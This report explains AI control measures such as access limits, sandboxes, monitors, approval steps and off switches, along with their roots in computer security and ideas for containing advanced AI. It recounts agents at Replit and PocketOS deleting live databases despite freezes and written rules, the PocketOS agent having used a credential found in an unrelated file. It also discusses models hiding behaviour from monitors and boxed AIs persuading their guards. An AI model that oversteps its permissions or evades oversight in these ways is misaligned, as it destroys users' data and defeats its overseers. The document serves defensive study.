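# AI control measures that limit a model's effect on the world

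## What a control measure is

An AI control measure is a restriction or check outside an AI model that limits what the model's outputs can cause. Examples include withholding a password, running the system on a sealed-off computer, logging what it does, making it wait for a person's approval, and keeping the means to switch it off. Developers use such measures because training does not yet produce models that anyone can fully trust, and because many models now act on live computer systems instead of only answering questions. Most of the ideas are older than today's models. For example, least privilege, the rule that each program or person gets only the access its task needs, comes from 1970s computer security.

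### From text to action

A large language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to run anything, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Turning a model into an agent requires a second piece of software, called a harness.

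The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a file. The harness reads the request, opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a request. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* summarizes the process as "The model never runs anything."

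A company might ask an AI agent to fix billing software that charges customers twice if they change plans in the middle of a month. The agent reads the code, looks through some customer records, edits a file, runs the tests and writes a note to the engineer in charge. At first, the edit changes only the file. Once the company releases the new version, the edit changes customers' billing accounts, which determine how much money leaves their banks on the first of the next month. The note affects what the engineer decides to do. Even a system with no tools, which can only write text, can do harm this way if somebody believes the text and acts on it.

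The control measures in this report limit persistent changes outside the agent system itself. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which the US standards agency asked industry for advice, calls these changes "external state".

### Two places to intervene

A model's reply changes a file or an account only when ordinary software carries out the requests in it. Developers can therefore train the model to produce different requests, or leave the model as it is and change what happens to the requests.

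Training aims at alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend. A misaligned model knowingly acts against that intent. Control measures limit a model's effect on the world, and a control protocol combines a set of them into one procedure for running a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides Google DeepMind's plans in the same way. The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. The second assumes that the first has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, a party with legitimate access that may not act in good faith. Ryan Greenblatt, Tomek Korbak and their colleagues have built a research programme on that assumption since 2023.

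The second line is useful because it works regardless of why the model produced a given output. If the agent has no password for the payment system, its request to move money fails, whether the cause was a bad goal, a misread file or a malicious user. For the same reason, control measures do not improve the model's work, and an agent under perfect restrictions can still write a bad correction.

Written instructions to a model are not control measures by the definition used here, because they have effect only if the model follows them. NIST does list prompt engineering, the careful wording of a model's instructions, among its system-level controls, alongside tool restrictions and monitoring. Two incidents show why this distinction matters. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during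 what the entrepreneur testing it had designated a "code and action freeze". Whatever form the freeze took, the agent could still write to the live database. In April 2026, an agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies, in nine seconds. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, had put explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The model could read those rules, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

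### Five measures around one agent

The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the software, much like the imagined billing agent, so the real case is a good check on the imagined one.

The simplest measure is to limit access. The company lets the billing agent read and edit the billing code and query a test database, but gives it no credentials for the live database, the payment processor or the email system. This prevents the agent from deleting invoices, issuing refunds or copying card numbers. A refused request also leaves a record, and if an agent that is supposed to be fixing a double charge tries to open the payroll system, that is worth investigating. Shah and colleagues point out that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human employees, which allows tighter limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper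 and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, goes further and recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring new authorisation for anything beyond it.

Access limits cannot prevent harm through the access the job requires. The billing agent has to edit the billing code, and that code moves money. Limits also fail if credentials are left where the agent can find them. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to order the deletion. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, such keys had broad permissions across environments. Tight limits can also leave the agent stuck. If the double charge appears only with certain live records, for example, an engineer has to find those records, remove the personal details and pass them to the agent.

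Isolation goes a step further by running the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. Here the sandbox would hold a copy of the billing software and a few thousand invented customers, with no connection to the internet. The agent could wipe every table or charge the same imaginary card ten thousand times without directly affecting live systems, and people could see how the correction behaves before anyone depends on it. But the corrected file eventually has to leave the sandbox to be used, and any flaw in it leaves too. Building the copy also takes work, and the copy is not fully realistic. For example, a pretend payment processor may never time out the way the real one does. PocketOS did have a separate test environment, but the storage that the agent deleted was tied to the live database, so the separation was incomplete.

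A monitor is a person or program that reviews a model's activity and can raise an alarm or block an action. Monitoring prevents harm only if the monitor can hold an action back while checking it, or if the harm is slow enough to stop after it is noticed. A colleague reading the PocketOS logs that evening would have found out about the database after it was already gone. A monitor for the billing agent might notice an edit to the code that rounds sums of money, which has nothing to do with plan changes. Because reading everything closely is expensive, Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheaper system reads all of the activity and passes suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors. Monitoring can also cause false alarms, delay if the monitor can block actions, and some loss of privacy, since a billing agent's logs will contain customers' data.

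Casper and Mindermann add that monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. They also warn that developers who train a model against a monitor's verdicts risk making the monitor less reliable. Shah and colleagues explain that the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

An approval rule blocks an action until somebody agrees to it, whereas monitoring lets the action go ahead unless it is flagged. The company might let the agent edit and test freely but require an engineer's consent before it releases the new version or refunds anyone. Singapore's official framework for agents, which Casper and Mindermann summarise, reserves approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others the user names. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, accepted the deletion without this kind of confirmation step.

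Approval prevents only what the reviewer recognises as wrong. A subtle flaw in four hundred lines of code may pass, particularly if the agent's summary makes the change sound routine. Approval also causes delays, since an agent that finishes at two in the morning must wait for an engineer who arrives at nine. A less obvious problem is approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told NIST that people who see many confirmation prompts start to approve without looking. The company then still has the delay but gets very little checking. Microsoft's answer was to send reviewers only the uncertain or higher-impact actions. The approver can also be a program. Shah and colleagues use "shield" for a system that verifies each action before it takes effect, and cite one that kept a data centre's AI-run cooling within safe limits. A billing shield could refuse any monthly run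 whose total differs from the previous month's by more than, say, five per cent.

The remaining measures are stopping the agent and undoing what it did. An off switch prevents further harm but doesn't undo past harm, and it works only if somebody has noticed a problem, so it depends on the other measures to reveal one. Casper and Mindermann want the switch outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with it, and want milder settings, such as slowing the agent down or pausing it. To undo effects, the company keeps the old version of the software and a copy of the database from before the release. Some effects are easier to undo than others. Engineers can restore a deleted record. They can refund a wrong charge, though the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee, but they cannot call back an email or a leaked list of card numbers. These measures require storage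 and upkeep, and a sudden stop can leave work unfinished, for instance with only half the customers billed. Backups also need to be stored apart from the live data. At PocketOS they were on the same volume, and one command deleted both, although Railway later restored the data.

No single measure covers the billing job, so developers combine several into a control protocol. For example, the agent might work in the sandbox without live credentials, after which a monitor reads the finished change, an engineer approves it, and the company releases it to a hundred customers with the old version ready to restore. The order matters because each step deals with something the previous one lets through. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Every step also takes time, and developers must judge how much delay to accept. Governments have begun to advise on this. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the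 US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from the US and four other countries issued joint guidance on adopting agents. In a passage quoted in a TinyFish newsletter, the agencies tell organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also recommend starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (as TechInformed reports), so billing would be a poor first choice.

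### Misalignment, misuse and mistakes

Shah and colleagues group the risks of AI by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm unknowingly. The fourth area, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no change to one system's safety controls would have prevented.

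The first three could all happen to the billing software. A bookkeeper might misuse the agent by asking it to round every invoice up and send the extra fractions of a cent to her own account. The agent might also, by mistake, delete a column that looks unused but that the tax department reads every quarter. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues imagine a system with a similar job, which is rewarded in training for each code change its developers accept and learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look.

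This scheme defines "knowingly" broadly. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted the harm, even if the model cannot put it into words. It counts as a mistake if the cause lies in circumstances the system had no information about. The scheme's example of a mistake is a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it. The test is clear in theory but hard to apply from outside the system. If the PocketOS agent had no information that the storage held live data, the deletion was a mistake. If it had that information, and training had taught it to push past obstacles, the case looks more like misalignment. The agent's later statement ("I guessed instead of verifying") does not settle which it was because, as Live Science notes, such systems generate text from patterns in their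 training data and the current conversation.

Several measures work even if no one knows whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or a mistake. Limited access and isolation restrict what the agent can do in all three cases, but they do not restrict the bookkeeper, who may have passwords of her own. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues therefore use "access restrictions" in a second sense, limits on who may use a dangerous model. Their plans for both misuse and misalignment also include monitoring, but the monitor has to watch the user's requests for misuse and the agent's actions for misalignment. Approval helps against mistakes and misaligned actions, but it fails against misuse if the bookkeeper is the one who approves. Undoing works best against mistakes, because an agent that has blundered will usually leave the backups alone, whereas an adversary, human or artificial, can attack them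 first or choose a harm that no backup repairs.

Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to withstand an adversary should also catch mistakes. Defences that catch mistakes won't necessarily withstand an adversary, and much current guidance doesn't cover the harder case, in which the model itself is the adversary. Casper and Mindermann state that the agent controls in their companion report address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. NIST likewise lists attacks on a model separately from the risk that an uncompromised model pursues misaligned objectives. A measure that is adequate against mistakes can therefore fail against an adversary. For example, a log that the billing agent can edit is good enough for tracing an honest error, but is of little use if the agent has a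 reason to change it.

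## Confinement and least privilege in computer security, from the 1970s

By 1972, the US Air Force needed computers that could guard against adversaries as well as mistakes, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machines. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from each machine and cleared every user for the most secret material on it. That was expensive, and a panel advising the Air Force thought secure sharing might cut the cost of running its classified systems by 20 to 40 per cent. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concluded that no commercial system could yet support such sharing safely. Their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so the controls limited errors but did little to stop deliberate attacks.

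Anderson's adversary is the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs on the machine. Keeping outsiders out does not stop this user, so the part of the system that runs programs has to limit each program to the files and other programs its user is allowed to use. AI developers adopted much the same view of an untrusted insider about fifty years later.

### The reference monitor

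As a defence, Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions in each cell. A payroll clerk's row might have "read" under the staff list and nothing under medical records.

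The checkpoint must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. If a program can alter the checkpoint, the checks are worthless. Unless the checkpoint is small, nobody can know that it works in every case.

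Anderson checked GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, against these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system did not qualify as the checkpoint itself, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and it was not tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken into it.

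These "tiger teams" tried to break into systems to test them. Anderson knew of none that had failed, but put little faith in them as a way to show that a system was secure. There may be other flaws besides the ones a team finds, and a team that doesn't get in may not have been good enough. The same limit applies to any safeguard that people test by attacking it, including those around AI models.

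Anderson thought existing machines could safely run a fixed query service, as long as its builders were trustworthy and its users could do nothing else with the machine. Letting users write their own programs made the problem hard.

NIST's catalogue of security controls still includes the three requirements almost word for word (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). However, NIST leaves this control out of all its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A likely reason is that mainstream operating systems now have tens of millions of lines of code, and few organisations could replace theirs with something small enough to verify.

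### The confinement problem

Even a perfect reference monitor leaves a problem, because some programs need sensitive data to do their job. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a "service", a program that belongs to someone else, on the customer's own data. For example, a company that rents a payroll program has to give it every employee's salary.

The service can then harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Bad results leave evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves none. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Lampson wanted a solution that would work for any program, without anyone having to inspect it first, and accepted that some programs would stop working when confined.

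Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Some go through storage that an outsider can read later. Others go through legitimate outputs, such as the bill, which the service's owner has to see. The rest go through covert channels, Lampson's term for side effects that nobody intended to carry information.

A program cannot leak information if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. But a program needs the operating system even to read its input, so Lampson called this total isolation "quite impractical". A looser rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are confined too, or if the customer trusts them. Confinement then depends on the trusted programs, above all the operating system, whose designers must find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity,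 and gave six examples that covered the full range he had thought of. If blocking a channel takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much information gets through.

Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and anything short of total isolation depends on trusted software that may also have flaws. This applies to sandboxing an AI agent as much as to confining a rented payroll program.

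### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave a more general reason why security is hard to prove. Security has a negative goal, preventing all unauthorised use, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that every possible threat had been considered. No known method could do that, so they offered eight design principles that experience had shown to make flaws rarer or less harmful. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five principles the year before, drawn from work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

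"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline whose reservations clerks can make or cancel a booking for any passenger they can name. Gate staff can also print the full passenger list for their flights. The airline may not want reservations clerks to print these lists, so that a police request for one goes to the right manager.

Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. An airline clerk without permission to print the whole list cannot print it by pressing the wrong key, and neither can a thief who has the clerk's password. The rule also shortens investigations, because if the list turns up in a newspaper, the airline only has to question the people who could have printed it. But somebody has to work out which permissions each job needs and keep them up to date. People tend to grant too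 many, because a missing permission stops work at once, while a surplus one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. The broad permissions on the digital key that the PocketOS agent found were surplus in this way.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it, so a new clerk starts with no access. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access that a clerk needs, the clerk can't work and will soon complain. If the system instead allows everything that isn't prohibited, and the administrator forgets a prohibition, the clerk can read something private and nobody may notice for years.

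Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, repairs and shutdown. If it instead saves time by reusing the result of a morning check, a clerk who changes jobs at noon might go on reading bookings until the evening.

Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs. An airline might release a passenger list to the police only after a manager and a company lawyer have each entered a password. A single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to release the list. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two different people give the correct command.

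Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible, especially machinery that they all depend on. If every office of the airline prints its lists through one shared program, a flaw in it affects every office, and one office's data may end up on another's printer. Separate copies would keep the offices' data apart, although identical copies would still have the same bugs. PocketOS had a similar problem when its live data and its backups depended on one storage volume.

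Of the other three principles, economy of mechanism means keeping designs simple, such as a permission check short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon. Open design means that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, so the airline could publish how its login system works as long as the passwords stay private. Psychological acceptability means that safeguards should be easy to use, because clerks will share one login if logging in takes ten minutes.

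Saltzer and Schroeder added two ideas from physical security, with reservations. One is to compare the work needed to break a safeguard with the attacker's resources. The other is to make sure that a break-in at least leaves a record, though they worried that an intruder who has taken over a computer may be able to erase it.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Simplicity and complete mediation are nearly the same as Anderson's requirements that the checkpoint be small and always invoked. Practitioners thus adopted the rules about who should have access more readily than the rules that make access checks reliable.

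### Defence in depth and the two-person rule

Designers of hazardous plants also rely on defence in depth. The term comes from the trench systems of the First World War, according to *Defense in Depth* by Thomas Wellock, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. The engineers who built plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War spoke of "lines of defense". These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. If the backup shutdown system also failed, a "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have appeared at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors.

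The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from an advisory group to the UN's nuclear agency, describes five levels:

1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Safety systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Operators manage severe accidents that go beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant once radioactive material has escaped.

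Prevention comes first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves its normal state. The advisory group also warned that having several levels does not justify running the plant while one of them is missing. Under this rule, the company with the billing agent could not skip the engineer's approval just because the monitor was working.

The two-person rule applies separation of privilege to dangerous work. For example, organisations that handle nuclear weapons do not leave anyone alone with them and require two people for critical steps. Each person must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. The rule catches mistakes as well as sabotage. It fails if the two people conspire, if both learned the same wrong procedure, or if one has stopped checking because the other has always been right before.

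### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails to stop a dangerous action 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independence also makes the safeguards easier to test. The IAEA group pointed out that when a plant has several independent levels, each one needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate moderate failure rates from experience. A few hundred trials give a fair estimate of a failure rate of 1 in 10, but a company would need many thousands to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a single safeguard.

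The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, the structure withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency diesel generators and some of the batteries meant to take over from them. The wave bypassed several safety layers and led to core melts in three units, according to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*.

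Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause, and the model treats the rest as independent.

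If beta is a tenth, each safeguard's failure probability of 0.1 consists of 0.01 from the shared cause and 0.09 from independent causes. All three safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs, with probability 0.01, or if each fails separately, with probability 0.09³, which is about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107, or roughly 1 in 93. The system is almost eleven times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent, even though each safeguard is just as reliable.

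The same calculation for other values of beta, with each safeguard still failing 1 time in 10, gives these chances that all of them fail together:

| Failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 912 |
| 10% | 1 in 55 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 30% | 1 in 29 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 33 |

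Extra safeguards reduce only the independent part of the risk. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance that all the safeguards fail can't fall below 1 in 100 even with a hundred of them, and two fully independent safeguards would match that. With three safeguards, halving the shared fraction to 5 per cent lowers the chance from 1 in 93 to about 1 in 171, while making each safeguard twice as reliable instead lowers it to about 1 in 196. Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers, and a company with three overlapping safeguards would usually do better to separate them than to add a fourth.

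A tenth is a realistic figure for some industrial equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for devices that carry out a safety action, such as valves. An older checklist goes as high as 30 per cent for the worst designs. These numbers depend heavily on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when a real one might disable only some. The IAEA group listed both common causes and software reliability as difficult to quantify. Figures for valves shouldn't be applied to AI monitors, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend on the exact figure.

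To find shared causes in advance, engineers look for features that several safeguards have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen call these coupling factors, and their list includes shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. At the billing company, one engineer might write the tests, set up the monitor and approve the release. If that engineer has misunderstood how refunds work, the same error passes all three checks. Giving the approval to someone from another team, who reads the code itself, would remove some of the overlap. Some industries, however, avoid mixing different kinds of equipment because the added complexity leads to maintenance mistakes.

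### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it weakens

Much of this applies to AI agents. Lampson wanted to confine programs that nobody had inspected, and the same approach suits large language models, which nobody fully understands. A model acts only through its harness, so the harness is an obvious place for a reference monitor, and Anderson's requirements are a good test of that monitor.

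An agent that can run its own code is like Anderson's programming user. One approved request to run a program can lead to many actions that the harness does not check, so the sandbox or the operating system must also check them. The checkpoint is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit the harness's settings. A short list of permitted actions may be small and simple enough to verify, but a large language model used as a monitor is not. By Anderson's standard, such a monitor can usefully supplement an access check but cannot replace it.

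The comparison weakens because ordinary programs do not plan. The rented payroll program could contain a trap door, a hidden way past the security controls, but its author had planned what it would do. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. If the system refuses one route, the agent can look for another, and a series of permitted steps can add up to something that nobody would have permitted. An agent may do this just to finish its job, without any bad intent.

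The calculation is also less reliable when an adversary plans its attack. A failure rate of 1 in 10 describes faults that occur more or less at random. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that careful design can make a user as unlikely as one wishes to bypass a safeguard by accident, but that this offers little protection against someone who does so deliberately. An adversary who knows of a weakness that three safeguards share will target it, however rarely it causes failures in ordinary use. Some AI safeguards may have a great deal in common. For example, a monitor built from the same model as the agent has the same design and training, so both may misjudge the same cases.

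Another difference is that punishment can deter people. An employee who steals data risks dismissal and prosecution, and one who needs an accomplice has to approach a colleague who may report them. Logs and the two-person rule work partly because of these risks. Lampson's customer has a similar remedy against bad work, since the owner of the service may have to pay. A model has no salary or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but whether that prospect affects its behaviour depends on what the model is pursuing, which the developer doesn't know. A log that would deter a dishonest clerk may therefore not deter a misaligned model. However, a company can test an agent in a way it can't test a clerk, by giving identical copies the same task a thousand times and counting how often they misbehave.

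Lampson's problem also lets a confined program tell its caller anything, as long as it passes no information to outsiders. That was reasonable for a payroll program, whose caller wanted only the right totals. But an AI system's answer can itself cause harm, and isolation cannot block its answers without making the system useless.

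## Proposals to contain advanced AI, 2002 to 2022

Lampson's customer had to worry about what the payroll program's author had planned. In the 2000s a small group of researchers took up the same problem for a program that might itself outwit people. They mostly had in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Their simplest idea was to keep it in a "box", a computer with no network connection and no machinery to operate, so that people could learn from the AI but it could not act directly on the outside world.

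A boxed AI is useful only if someone can communicate with it. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran role-playing tests in which one person played the boxed AI and another played its guard, and the guard sometimes agreed to let the AI out. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued more generally against boxes in 1993. If an AI thinks a million times faster than its keepers, it has the equivalent of more than a century to work out what to tell them in each hour that passes.

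### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea at length.

An oracle has no tools, but its answers can still do harm when people act on them, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered more than physical security. They discussed which questions are safe to ask, how to measure an oracle's accuracy, and the risk that it manipulates the people it talks to. They concluded that even this narrow kind of AI "presents considerable challenges".

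In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to "yes" or "no" answers. Each answer carries one bit of information, which leaves little room for persuasion or hidden messages. But twenty answers are enough to pick out one message from about a million. The restriction also makes the oracle much less useful, since getting a four-hundred-line correction to billing software would take thousands of questions.

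Bostrom suggested another partial remedy: build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and show people an answer only if all of them agree. The oracles could still all fail for the same reason, since those with similar training may share an unwanted goal.

As late as 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended that developers build an oracle without internet access instead of a general-purpose agent if superintelligence were known to be ten years away. But developers have since given their models tools.

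### Bostrom's four methods

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed boxes and oracles in a wider scheme. Bostrom saw controlling AI as an especially hard version of employers' old problem of making sure that the people they hire serve their interests. A developer can use "motivation selection", which gives the AI acceptable goals and roughly corresponds to alignment, or "capability control", which limits what the AI can do whatever its goals are. The philosopher John Danaher describes four kinds of capability control, and Bostrom's doubts about each, in a chapter summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

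Boxing can be physical, removing devices through which the AI could act, or informational, restricting what it can read and write. Bostrom thought physical boxing was simple and sensible, but worried that it might have subtle flaws, such as a covert channel nobody had thought to block, and might give its builders false confidence. Informational boxing relies on human gatekeepers, whom an AI may be able to trick.

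Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves the AI's goals. In the version that Danaher found most interesting, the AI's final goal is to collect reward tokens. These are strings of numbers that the developers create in advance, store securely and destroy if the AI tries to take them. The AI tries to maximise a quantity called utility. The first token gives it 99 per cent of the maximum, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on.

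Bostrom supposed that the AI always expects at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token if it defects, and a risk below 1 per cent if it cooperates. If losing one token also means losing all later ones, defecting is worth at most 98 per cent of the maximum, even if it brings the AI everything else it wants. The next token carries 99 per cent of the total value, so cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, from that token alone. The AI therefore cooperates, and it has little reason to take risks for the sake of the distant future because so little of the value lies there.

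The argument depends on what the AI believes about its keepers. It might doubt that they will keep giving it reward tokens, perhaps because they could fall ill or lose power, and so take dangerous precautions. The keepers might also be unable to tell whether the AI's work was good enough to reward. Danaher also noticed that this method seems to overlap with motivation selection. The overlap is serious because the tokens give no control over an AI that doesn't want them, and making it want them is itself an alignment problem.

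Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware, with little memory, or on a narrow range of data. An AI that is stunted too little may overcome the handicap, but too much stunting leaves developers with an ordinary program. Narrow data may also reveal more than they seem to. For example, an AI that receives only facts about the chemistry of peptides might infer a good deal about the people who collected them.

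Tripwires shut a project down if the AI crosses a set limit. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to breach containment, ability tripwires detect unexpectedly strong or fast-growing skills, and content tripwires detect suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, alongside other methods. He also thought an advanced AI might get round them in an unforeseen way, and developers might tire of stopping work and switch them off. Somebody therefore needs the authority to keep tripwires in place, even when an alarm delays a valuable product.

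### Why Bostrom saw containment as a supplement

Bostrom did not expect any of these methods to restrain a superintelligence permanently. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter-by-chapter summary, this is why Bostrom's book moves on from control to values, since an AI that people cannot restrain forever needs to have goals they can live with by the time the restraints fail. Bostrom also wanted developers to put controls in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to constrain.

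*Superintelligence 13* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, even if they work. People cannot use its full abilities while it is restricted, and a less careful developer may meanwhile build an unrestricted one. On this view, capability control resembles a slowdown in AI research, because it gives people more time to find a better solution.

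Some readers thought Bostrom was too gloomy. Grace quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who felt in his review that the book gave too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Cutting the power would stop a machine in one building if somebody realised the danger in time. It is harder to do with a system that runs in many data centres, and it would not stop an AI that behaves well until it no longer depends on that building's power.

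Grace's own objection, which has held up better, is that a restricted AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its developers' goals, or might at least help the developers reach a more stable situation. Capability control would then be worth having even if it only worked for a while. The objection is strongest for systems well short of superintelligence, which may be capable enough to help with safety research but not to defeat every restriction.

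The two kinds of control can also make each other easier. Joe Carlsmith's later essay *Option control* argues that limits on an AI's options still matter even if its motives must also be acceptable. Weaker inhibitions are enough to keep an AI from trying to take over if its chances of success are poor. *Superintelligence 14* reports Bostrom's view that developers should look for the best set of methods for their situation rather than a single best method.

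### The incomputability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) went further than Bostrom and claimed that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it could not be general.

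Alfonseca and colleagues then imagined a perfect harm checker. It takes any program R and any input D, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether running R on D will harm people. The proof that no such checker can exist has four steps:

1. Take any program T, with any input I, and ask whether T ever stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and afterwards does something known to harm people.
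3. The new program harms people only if it gets past the first stage, which happens only if T stops.
4. A perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extended the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that its instructions include harmful actions. Under these assumptions, checking the machine would mean checking every possible program.

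*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepted the proof but not the conclusion that many press reports had drawn from it. The proof concerns a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since developers could design even a very capable AI not to.

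Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, worked for restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want to use on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the whole state of the world as its input. CSER granted that the effects of complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk. Computability theory cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is over how far people can restrict an AI and still get what they want from it.

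### Refusing whatever is not shown to be harmless

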